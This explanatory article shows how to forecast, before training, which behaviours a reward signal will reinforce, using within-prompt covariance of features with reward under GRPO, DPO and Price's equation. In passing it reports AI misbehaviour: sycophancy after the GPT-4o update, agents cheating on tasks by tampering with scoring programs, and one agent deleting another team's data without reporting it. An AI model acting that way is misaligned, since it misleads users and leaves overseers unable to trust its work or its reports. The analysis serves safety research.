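# Predicting which behaviours a reward signal will reinforce before policy training

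## What does it mean for a reward to reinforce a behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score, called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train the model to continue ordinary text. They then use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful, more cautious with dangerous requests, or better at mathematics and programming.

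The developer intends the reward to measure some quality of the output, but other features tend to correlate with high rewards too. Long answers may score higher than short ones, and flattering answers higher than plain ones. Because the training algorithm has access only to the reward, it reinforces these features along with the intended quality. Predicting which behaviours a reward will reinforce means finding out, before the training run, what the high-scoring outputs have in common. This can be done without training anything, because the model, the prompts and the scoring method already exist at that point.

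### One prompt and four answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one response from that distribution. The distribution is called a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the response and $x$ is the prompt. A *rollout* is one response drawn from the policy or, when the model works as an agent with tools, one whole sequence of actions.

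Suppose that a user plans to put all their savings into a café that opens only at night, in a street with no night-time trade, and asks for an opinion. The policy produces four rollouts, and a *reward signal* gives each a number. (The example and its figures are invented.)

| Answer | Warns about the lack of trade | Praises the plan | Words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 180 | 1.5 | +1.4 |
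| B | no | yes | 120 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| C | yes | no | 90 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| D | no | no | 50 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

The rewards can come from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the network learns to predict the choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the responses' scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, not on their absolute level. The gap of 1.4 between A and D therefore means an 80% chance that a rater would pick A, and the gap of 0.2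 between B and C means a 55% chance that the rater would pick B.

An *AI judge*, another language model given scoring instructions, can replace the raters. For mathematics and code, developers often use a *verifier*, a program that runs unit tests or compares the final result with a known one and typically returns 1 or 0. All of these signals lose information, and Wang and colleagues attribute a typical weakness to each. Reward models pick up easily learned features associated with approval, such as an authoritative tone. AI judges pass on their own biases. A verifier that checks only the final result gives a sound derivation and a fabricated one the same score if their results match.

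The last column of the table contains the *advantage*, which measures how far a reward lies above or below what one would have expected for that prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the expectation from the other answers. It samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and computes for each rollout $i$

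$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The four rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so answer A's advantage is (1.5 − 0.8)/0.5 = 1.4. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise each rollout's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. A receives a strong push upwards and D an equally strong push downwards, while B and C receive weak pushes in opposite directions. If every answer had scored ten points more, the advantages would be the same. If all four had scored the same, every numerator would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, however good or bad the answers were.

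Repeated over many thousands of prompts, such updates can carry the policy a long way from where it started, into responses on which the reward signal is no longer reliable. Many training runs therefore include a penalty for drifting. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

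Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. For a response that the new policy gives ten times as often as the reference, this logarithm is $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to increase reward. The optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

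Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the human comparisons without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without fresh rollouts. Each item of data consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

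The expression falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference. If a rater picked B over C, training on that pair favours praise over the warning. The labels play the same role as rewards in GRPO, so one can likewise ask what the chosen responses have more of than the rejected ones.

### A behaviour as an average

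The algorithms above operate on whole responses, and nothing in the formulas mentions praise or length. To speak of a behaviour one needs a further quantity. A *feature* $f(x,y)$ is any property of a response that one can measure: 1 if the answer praises the plan and 0 if it does not, or the number of words. The strength of the corresponding behaviour in a policy is the average of the feature over the policy's outputs on a fixed collection of prompts $D$:

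$$m_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,y)\big].$$

We would estimate from the four rollouts above that the policy praises such plans half the time and writes 110 words on average. Every measurement has to use the same collection of prompts, since otherwise the average could change because the prompts had become harder or more personal.

This is a special case of a definition in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that research on explaining what reinforcement-learning agents do constantly used the word "behaviour" but had no formal definition of it. *BXRL* defines a behaviour measure as any function $m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$ from policies to numbers, where a larger number means that the policy exhibits the behaviour more strongly. The definition draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of dispositions, in which being a smoker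 means being likely to smoke in certain conditions. *BXRL* takes from Ryle the idea that a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope outside which the agent's actions are irrelevant.

One of their examples shows why we should look at how often a behaviour occurs rather than at single outputs. A music recommender with access to millions of songs works well, except that it answers 10% of queries with *The Final Countdown*. No single recommendation needs explaining, because the song is good, so the fault lies only in how often the system recommends it. Similarly, when a chatbot praises its users, any one compliment may be deserved, and the problem is visible only in how often it gives them.

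The definition needs some adjustment in practice for language models. Rachum and colleagues compute their measures directly from action probabilities over a fixed set of observations, which avoids sampling noise and lets them differentiate the measures with respect to the model's parameters. This is feasible for a simulated car with a handful of possible manoeuvres, but nobody can sum over all possible 200-word answers, so measures for text have to be estimated from sampled rollouts, with some error. For a yes-or-no feature with a true rate of one half, the standard error is 25 percentage points with four independent samples and 2.5 with 400.

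The definition is also very permissive. Expected reward itself counts as a behaviour measure, and Rachum and colleagues grant that in complex domains many correlated measures may exist for the same core behaviour. For example, one could measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting compliments, agreement with the user's stated opinion, or correct answers that the model gives up when the user protests. A forecast about one of these measures does not cover the others. Rachum and colleagues do not test any method of explanation or prediction, so their work only offers a precise way to state what a forecast is about.

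With that in hand, *reinforcement* has a plain meaning. A reward reinforces a behaviour if training on that reward causes $m_f$ to rise:

$$m_f(\pi_{\text{after}}) - m_f(\pi_{\text{before}}) > 0.$$

The reward has to cause the rise in the behaviour. Developers often change several things at once, and new training documents could make answers longer even if the reward had no effect. A clean test would repeat the run with the rewards shuffled at random among the answers in each group and compare the two results. The rise is also an average across prompts. A policy may praise business plans more and poems less, and praise has still increased overall if the first change outweighs the second.

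### Ranking and goals are separate matters

Whether a reward ranks answers correctly is a separate question from which features it will strengthen. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. The reward in the café example does this, because it scores B, which flatters and leaves out the danger, above C, which gives the warning.

If those two rewards are swapped, so that C gets 0.9 and B gets 0.7, both answers with the warning score higher than both answers without it, as the developer wanted. But the two answers that praise the plan still total 2.2 points, against 1.0 for the two that do not. Praise is still correlated with reward, and training on groups like this one will tend to increase it. The reward signal would nonetheless get a perfect score on a test of how often it ranks answers with the warning above answers without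 it. Conversely, a reward that misorders answers at random may be useless for its purpose without reinforcing any particular feature.

A reinforced behaviour is also distinct from the goal, if any, that the trained model ends up with. Rachum and colleagues treat explanations of goals as a separate category in their classification of the earlier literature, where 192 of the surveyed papers set out to explain an agent's policy as a whole, 105 to explain single actions, and only 3 to explain what the agent is optimising for. If praise rises from half of the café answers to nine in ten, the model may have acquired a narrow habit that business plans trigger, or something closer to an aim of pleasing whoever assigns the score. Both possibilities fit the same average on the training prompts, so a prediction about $m_f$ does not distinguish them. They would differ only on other prompts, where the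 second could be much worse. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can spread into deception, so the difference matters in practice.

### Why developers want a forecast

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *expanding on sycophancy*, said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that the changes "in aggregate" had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025), which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening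 Flattery*).

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, the clicks add 0.5, and the developer gives the clicks weight $w$. Flattery then changes the total reward by $0.5w - 0.3$, which is negative when $w$ is below 0.6 and positive when it is above. Inspecting each signal separately would not reveal which case applies, so one has to examine the combined reward at the weights the training run will use.

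According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's later offline evaluations missed the problem, and testers were told to assess tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, in which a small share of users tries the new version. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests. The company was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward, and a model trained to collect approving clicks can be expected to score well on that measure.

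A forecast would have involved sampling several answers to each of many prompts from the old model, scoring them with the new mixture, and checking whether the flattering ones now scored higher than the others. Someone would have had to include flattery in the list of features to check, or use a method that finds features without a list. We can only guess whether the forecast would have worked here. OpenAI called its own diagnosis an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

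Flattery is a mild case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Agents that write code or manage files can do this more crudely, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models it lists, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

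The exact rankings deserve little weight. Faisal notes that the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.7%, while the tracker gives 0.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 62 percentage points. It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the rewards, because the tracker tests finished models, whose training also differed in many other ways. Rates vary widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which the tracker dates to November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

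## Why does correlation with reward within a group predict what training will strengthen?

When training penalizes drift from the starting policy, the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of that policy toward higher reward. As the tilt grows stronger, a feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward.

### From the tilt to a covariance

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof of the tilt. Fix one prompt and treat the probability of each response as a separate variable. Training then seeks the probabilities that maximise

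$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to their summing to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, the tilt is $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. In the café example, answer A scores 1.4 more than answer D, so with $\beta = 1$ the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against D by $e^{1.4}$, about 4.1.

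Now write $t = 1/\beta$ for the strength of the tilt. At $t = 0$ we have the starting policy, and as $t$ grows the penalty weakens. The average of a feature under the tilted policy is

$$m_f(t) = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{t r(y)} f(y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{t r(y)}},$$

and the quotient rule gives its derivative:

$$\frac{d m_f}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_t[f r] - \mathbb{E}_t[f]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(f, r).$$

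The subscript means that the averages run over the tilted policy's responses. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. At $t = 0$ everything on the right comes from the starting policy, so for a weak tilt the feature shifts by about $\mathrm{Cov}_0(f, r)/\beta$, and one can estimate that number without training anything. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result together with an exact version for a tilt of any strength:

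$$m_f(t) - m_f(0) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(f, e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

To see how good the approximation is, suppose that the four café answers are the only possible ones and that each starts with a probability of 25%. With $\beta = 2$ we get:

| Feature | Starting average | Covariance with reward | Correlation with reward | First-order forecast | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
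| Warns about the lack of trade | 50% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Praises the plan | 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Words | 110 | 23.5 | 0.99 | 121.8 | 121.8 |

The formula does not depend on why a feature correlates with reward, because training changes the probability of whole responses. If long answers score well only because they tend to contain more warnings, raising the probability of high-scoring answers still raises the probability of long ones. In most fields, a correlation does not reliably predict the effect of an intervention, since the two quantities may share a cause.

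Covariance also adds across the parts of a reward. If the total reward is $r_1 + w r_2$, a feature's covariance with it is $\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_1) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_2)$, so the earlier calculation about flattery and thumbs-up clicks works for any feature. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) likewise treats the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, some of which merely correlate with people's preferences and were never meant to be rewarded.

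### Correlation and covariance rank features differently

The covariances in the table are 0.20 for praise and 23.5 for words, but the second is larger only because we count words in units of one. Counting in hundreds of words would make it 0.235. To compare unlike features we need a measure without units. Divide the reward by its standard deviation, so that $t$ now multiplies this rescaled reward, and the first-order shift becomes

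$$\Delta m_f \approx t\,\rho\,\sigma_f,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between feature and reward and $\sigma_f$ is the feature's standard deviation. Dividing both sides by $\sigma_f$ shows that the correlation ranks features by how far they move relative to their own spread, whereas the covariance ranks them by the raw size of the movement.

GRPO does this rescaling in every group. If we multiply each café answer's advantage by its word count and average the four products, we get 47, which equals $\rho\sigma_f$ for that group.

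Ranking features by correlation with reward can give a different order from ranking them by covariance, even when the features are yes-or-no. Suppose 2% of answers contain a fabricated quotation, with a correlation of 0.3 with reward, and 50% contain a bulleted list, with a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviations of the two features are 0.14 and 0.5. A tilt of $t = 0.1$ raises the share of answers with fabrications from 2% to about 2.4% and the share with lists from 50% to 51%. Fabrications therefore rank first by correlation, but lists rank first by covariance. The correlation ranking is more useful for spotting rare but serious faults, and the covariance ranking is more useful for predicting how the typical answer will look after training.

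For any yes-or-no feature the covariance takes a simple form, which Shapira and colleagues also derive:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, r) = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0).$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers with the feature, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without it. Café answers with praise average 1.2 and those without it average 0.4, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. The sign of the gap in average reward predicts whether training will strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. A model that almost always gives the same answer to a factual question, whatever the user believes, will therefore hardly change at first, even if the reward strongly favours agreeing with the user.

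### Why each prompt needs its own comparison

With several prompts instead of one, pooling all the answers and computing a single correlation can give the wrong sign. In the following example, two prompts each have four equally likely answers, and length is measured in hundreds of words.

| | Lengths | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.77 |
| Prompt B | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.77 |
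| All eight answers pooled | | | −0.18 |

Within each prompt, longer answers do better. But prompt B is harder and calls for longer answers, so length is correlated with failure in the pooled data. The pooled covariance of −0.25 is the sum of the average covariance within prompts, +0.375, and the covariance between the two prompts' averages, −0.625.

Training cannot act on the second part because the policy does not choose its prompts. The tilt rescales the probabilities for each prompt separately, so it can only move probability between answers to the same prompt. With $\beta = 1$, the average length rises from 2.5 to 2.78 on prompt A and from 7.5 to 7.95 on prompt B, whereas a prediction based on the pooled correlation would have been that answers get shorter.

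GRPO removes differences between prompts by subtracting each group's average reward, and DPO removes them by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that, across a collection of prompts, a behaviour increases under a sufficiently weak tilt if its within-prompt covariance with reward is positive on average. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes each prompt's weight in that average.

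Shapira and colleagues tested whether the difference in average reward between agreeing with a user and correcting them predicts, for each prompt, if optimization will increase sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 128 responses to each, instructing the model to agree with the user in 64 and to correct the user in the other 64. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. Agreeing scored higher on average than correcting on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers from an unmodified model and keeps the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward difference predicted these changes even though the researchers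 had measured it on responses from a different model.

Best-of-$N$ leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it tests selection by reward, not training. Shapira and colleagues also report that the model was more sycophantic overall after training with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, even though the reward gap favoured correction on most prompts. The two findings are compatible because an average can be positive when most of its terms are negative, but the comparison does not check the rule on individual prompts.

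### Rewards that only pass or fail

A verifier usually returns 1 or 0, and the covariance then reduces to a comparison of successes with failures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive this for GRPO. Let $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group succeed. The average reward is $n/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(G-n)}/G$, so each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. If a feature occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the advantages of the rollouts that contain it sum to

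$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

The square root is positive in any group with both successes and failures, so the sign of the bracket determines the direction. Training strengthens the feature if it is more frequent among successes than among failures. For a feature such as length, the same algebra gives the average length among successes minus the average length among failures. This difference is two hundred words for both prompts in the table above.

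GRPO can therefore discourage a feature that appears in many successful answers. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and a dubious shortcut occurs in two of the successes and three of the failures. The bracket is 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning, a common alternative, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the shortcut in the two that contain it.

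Abdulsalam and colleagues compared the two methods in an artificial task where they could check every step. They invented a grammar with 20 symbols, each of which expands into one or more longer strings. Replacing such a string with its symbol is called a contraction. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, first learned single expansions and contractions. It then had to contract long strings to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, the units in which it writes. On the harder problems, the ordinary route took too many steps to fit this limit, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts.

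Some shortcuts were valid because they merged permitted steps. For example, if the grammar allows "ae" to contract to "c" and "bc" to "a", then a model can validly go straight from "bae" to "a". Other shortcuts were spurious because no combination of permitted steps could produce them. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and ended in the target symbol, and 0 otherwise. The verifier did not check whether the steps were valid, so an answer with a spurious step could still earn full reward.

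Rejection fine-tuning and GRPO used the same prompts and sampled four rollouts per prompt. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and GRPO overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. The pretrained model had solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Under GRPO, valid merged steps became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, but most were spurious. GRPO kept spurious steps rare, although its reward did not penalise them.

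We would expect this pattern if spurious steps are more common in failures than in successes. But Abdulsalam and colleagues use the formula to explain the result after the fact, and they call it a directional argument that leaves out parts of the algorithm, including the drift penalty. They also point out that with unlimited samples and very small steps, rejection fine-tuning would push in the same direction as GRPO. Imitating successes makes a feature more common if it appears more often in successes than in all answers, which is equivalent to appearing more often in successes than in failures. They think the methods diverge because, in practice, rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copies small batches of accepted answers, including whatever those answers happen to contain.

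A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model from Alibaba, to simplify logical circuits. The starting version had learned only to remove one logic gate at a time, but the problems all required shortcuts. They were divided into four increasingly difficult categories of 40 problems each. With GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, respectively, using 16 attempts per problem. The starting version rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Every step in the GRPO model's successful solutions was valid. The experiment compared GRPO only with the starting version, so it does not show how well imitation would have worked.

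### The same identity in evolutionary theory

Biologists have used this covariance since 1970, when George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the form given in *The Price equation program* (2018), if individuals pass on their trait values unchanged, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z),$$

where $z$ is the trait and $w$ is relative fitness, the number of descendants an individual leaves compared with the average. Responses take the place of individuals, and the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability takes the place of fitness. Under the tilt this factor is $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its average, which turns Price's equation into the exact result of Shapira and colleagues.

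Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the equation to GRPO. They call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads or declines even though the reward does not target it. In their simplest simulation, a policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and each action's hidden quality determined its chance of reward. They gave some actions a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, as one would expect if correlation is enough to change how common a trait is.

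We can check the rule by hand in their experiment with arithmetic questions. Each question had four options and a hint naming one of them, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. Suppose a model that ignores the hint guesses among the other three options. Following a correct hint then always earns the reward, while ignoring it never does. If the hint is wrong, following it earns nothing and ignoring it earns the reward a third of the time. If a share $h$ of the hints is correct, the average advantage of following them over ignoring them is $h - (1-h)/3$, which is zero at $h = 25\%$. A model that could solve every question unaided would never gain by following the hints, however accurate they were.

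Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with hints that were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. When the hints were correct at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the later test. At 10% or 25%, changing a wrong hint had almost no effect on their answers. The switch happens between 25% and 50%, which fits the calculation for a model that guesses, but five settings are too few to locate it precisely.

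In a third experiment, they studied a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that decomposes a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Before training the model on school mathematics problems, they selected the five features most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated, and five with a correlation near zero. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the near-zero ones stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model kept getting better at the problems after that. The starting correlations therefore indicated the direction of change but not its eventual size.

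The same paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between the changes calculated with Price's equation and the measured changes. Soubki and colleagues computed the fitness term from each response's probability before and after an update, which required the trained model, so the correlation doesn't show that the equation can predict changes before training. They describe the equation as a form of accounting between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training. It can predict changes only if something known in advance, such as the reward, replaces the measured change in probability.

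Price's full equation has a second term for changes in the trait values. This term is zero for features of the text, because a flattering sentence remains flattering after an update. But the internal activity that a sentence produces can change as the model's parameters change. Soubki and colleagues kept the term at zero by training only the layers above the one they measured, which they concede may be impractical in realistic settings.

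### Where the formula is only approximate

The first-order result is accurate only for a small step. With $\beta = 0.25$, the café forecast for praise would be an impossible 130%, while the exact optimum is 96%. The covariance changes as the policy changes. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* makes the same point about populations, where the covariance at one moment gives only the immediate response of a trait's average. Later changes depend on finer details of how the trait and fitness vary together.

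A strong tilt can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives the highest rewards so much weight. Suppose half of a model's answers are candid and always score 1. The other half are flattering and score 0.7 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise, an average of 0.93. A weak tilt slightly reduces flattery. But with $\beta = 1$, the rare high scores dominate and flattery rises from 50% to about 58%. Shapira and colleagues warn of this case. One can check for it by using $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $r$, though the estimate may then depend on a handful of answers.

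The derivation also assumed that training can adjust the probability of every response freely. An ordinary gradient step behaves differently even in the simplest setting, the softmax policy. Each response there has its own parameter $\theta_y$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gradient of expected reward with respect to $\theta_y$ is $\pi(y)A(y)$, where $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the policy's average. The tilt adds $A(y)/\beta$ to $\theta_y$ however probable the response is, whereas a gradient step also scales the change by the response's current probability. The research group Geodesic explored this in a toy model with three actions. If two actions earn the same top reward and one starts out twice as likely as the other, the tilt preserves that ratio, but the ordinary gradient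 keeps increasing it.

This difference can change the sign of a forecast. Suppose a policy gives one flattering answer 40% of the time, with a reward of 0.6, and one rude answer 20% of the time, with a reward of 0. The remaining 40% consists of twenty candid answers, each with a probability of 2% and a reward of 1. Answers without flattery have an average reward of 0.67, so the tilt reduces flattery. An ordinary gradient step increases it, because the step pushes the common rude answer down strongly and each rare candid answer up only weakly, so flattery gains part of the probability that the rude answer loses.

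The natural policy gradient removes the discrepancy by rescaling each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For softmax policies, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that this step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of that action's advantage. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) derives the same step by maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The covariance rule would therefore hold for each small natural-gradient step, even without a drift penalty.

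The optimisers used on language models match neither description exactly, and some evidence suggests that this matters. The entropy of a policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, should fall when probable responses also have high advantages. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the change as $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi, A)$ for a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared covariances of this kind with the entropy changes in real training runs and found only weak correlations. The paper suggests the reason may be that the theory assumes a different optimiser from the one used in practice.

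Responses in a language model also share parameters, so raising one response's probability moves others. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, that is, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make it more likely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the rate at which that log-probability changes in training as

$$\eta \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \langle g_i, g_j \rangle,$$

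where the inner product $\langle g_i, g_j \rangle$ measures how far the two directions overlap. If different responses did not overlap, each would rise or fall with its own advantage. When all the directions are similar and the failed attempts have much larger gradients, every sampled response becomes less likely, including the correct ones. The probability they lose goes to responses outside the sample, whose features nobody has measured.

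Finally, the estimate needs enough answers. Four are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but unrelated quantities can correlate by chance in a sample that small. With 100 groups of four, a feature unrelated to the reward will typically show a within-group correlation between −0.11 and +0.11. Training also works from samples, so it may depart from an accurate forecast. In the small simulated world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the policy adopted a new action only if enough groups contained a success with it. The threshold was about 35 groups, and near it the outcome depended on chance, so two runs with the same reward could end differently.

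## How is the prediction made, step by step?

A forecast requires a few thousand answers from the model about to be trained, the reward signal for the planned run, and a list of features to measure. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Take $n$ prompts from the training set and sample a group of $G$ rollouts for each. Use the same checkpoint, length limit and temperature (the setting that controls how varied the samples are) as in the planned run.
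2. Score every rollout with the complete reward, including all penalties and weights. Drop any group whose scores are all equal, because it would contribute nothing to the update.
3. Measure every feature on every rollout.
4. Within each group, subtract the average reward from the rewards and the average feature value from the feature values. For GRPO, also divide the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which turns them into advantages.
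5. Compute each feature's correlation with reward across all the remaining rollouts.
6. Discard correlations that chance could have produced, merge features that measure the same thing, and rank the rest.
7. For each feature near the top, read pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with a high value and one with a low value, and work out what the feature measures.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to the formula

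$$\rho_f = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (f_{ij} - \bar f_i)\,A_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (f_{ij} - \bar f_i)^2 \;\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the feature's value in rollout $j$ of group $i$, $\bar f_i$ is the group's average and $A_{ij}$ is the advantage. For a single group, such as the four café answers, this is the ordinary correlation. The output is a list of features that training will probably strengthen or weaken, and someone still has to compare it with what the designer wanted.

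### Forecasts with a short list

A version of this procedure with only five features has passed a demanding test. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how a policy would respond if its developer changed the reward model partway through training. Their policy, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had learned to format its answers heavily, averaging about 16 headers and bold phrases and 15 list markers per answer. They retrained the reward model in eight ways, each with a different combination of scores for headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth copy, the placebo, kept the old preferences.

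Before any training run, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and scored them with all the reward models. Within each prompt, they computed the covariance between each feature and the change in score. (A first training run has no earlier reward to compare with, so the change in score is the reward itself.) They then trained each of six starting policies against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs of 200 steps each. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

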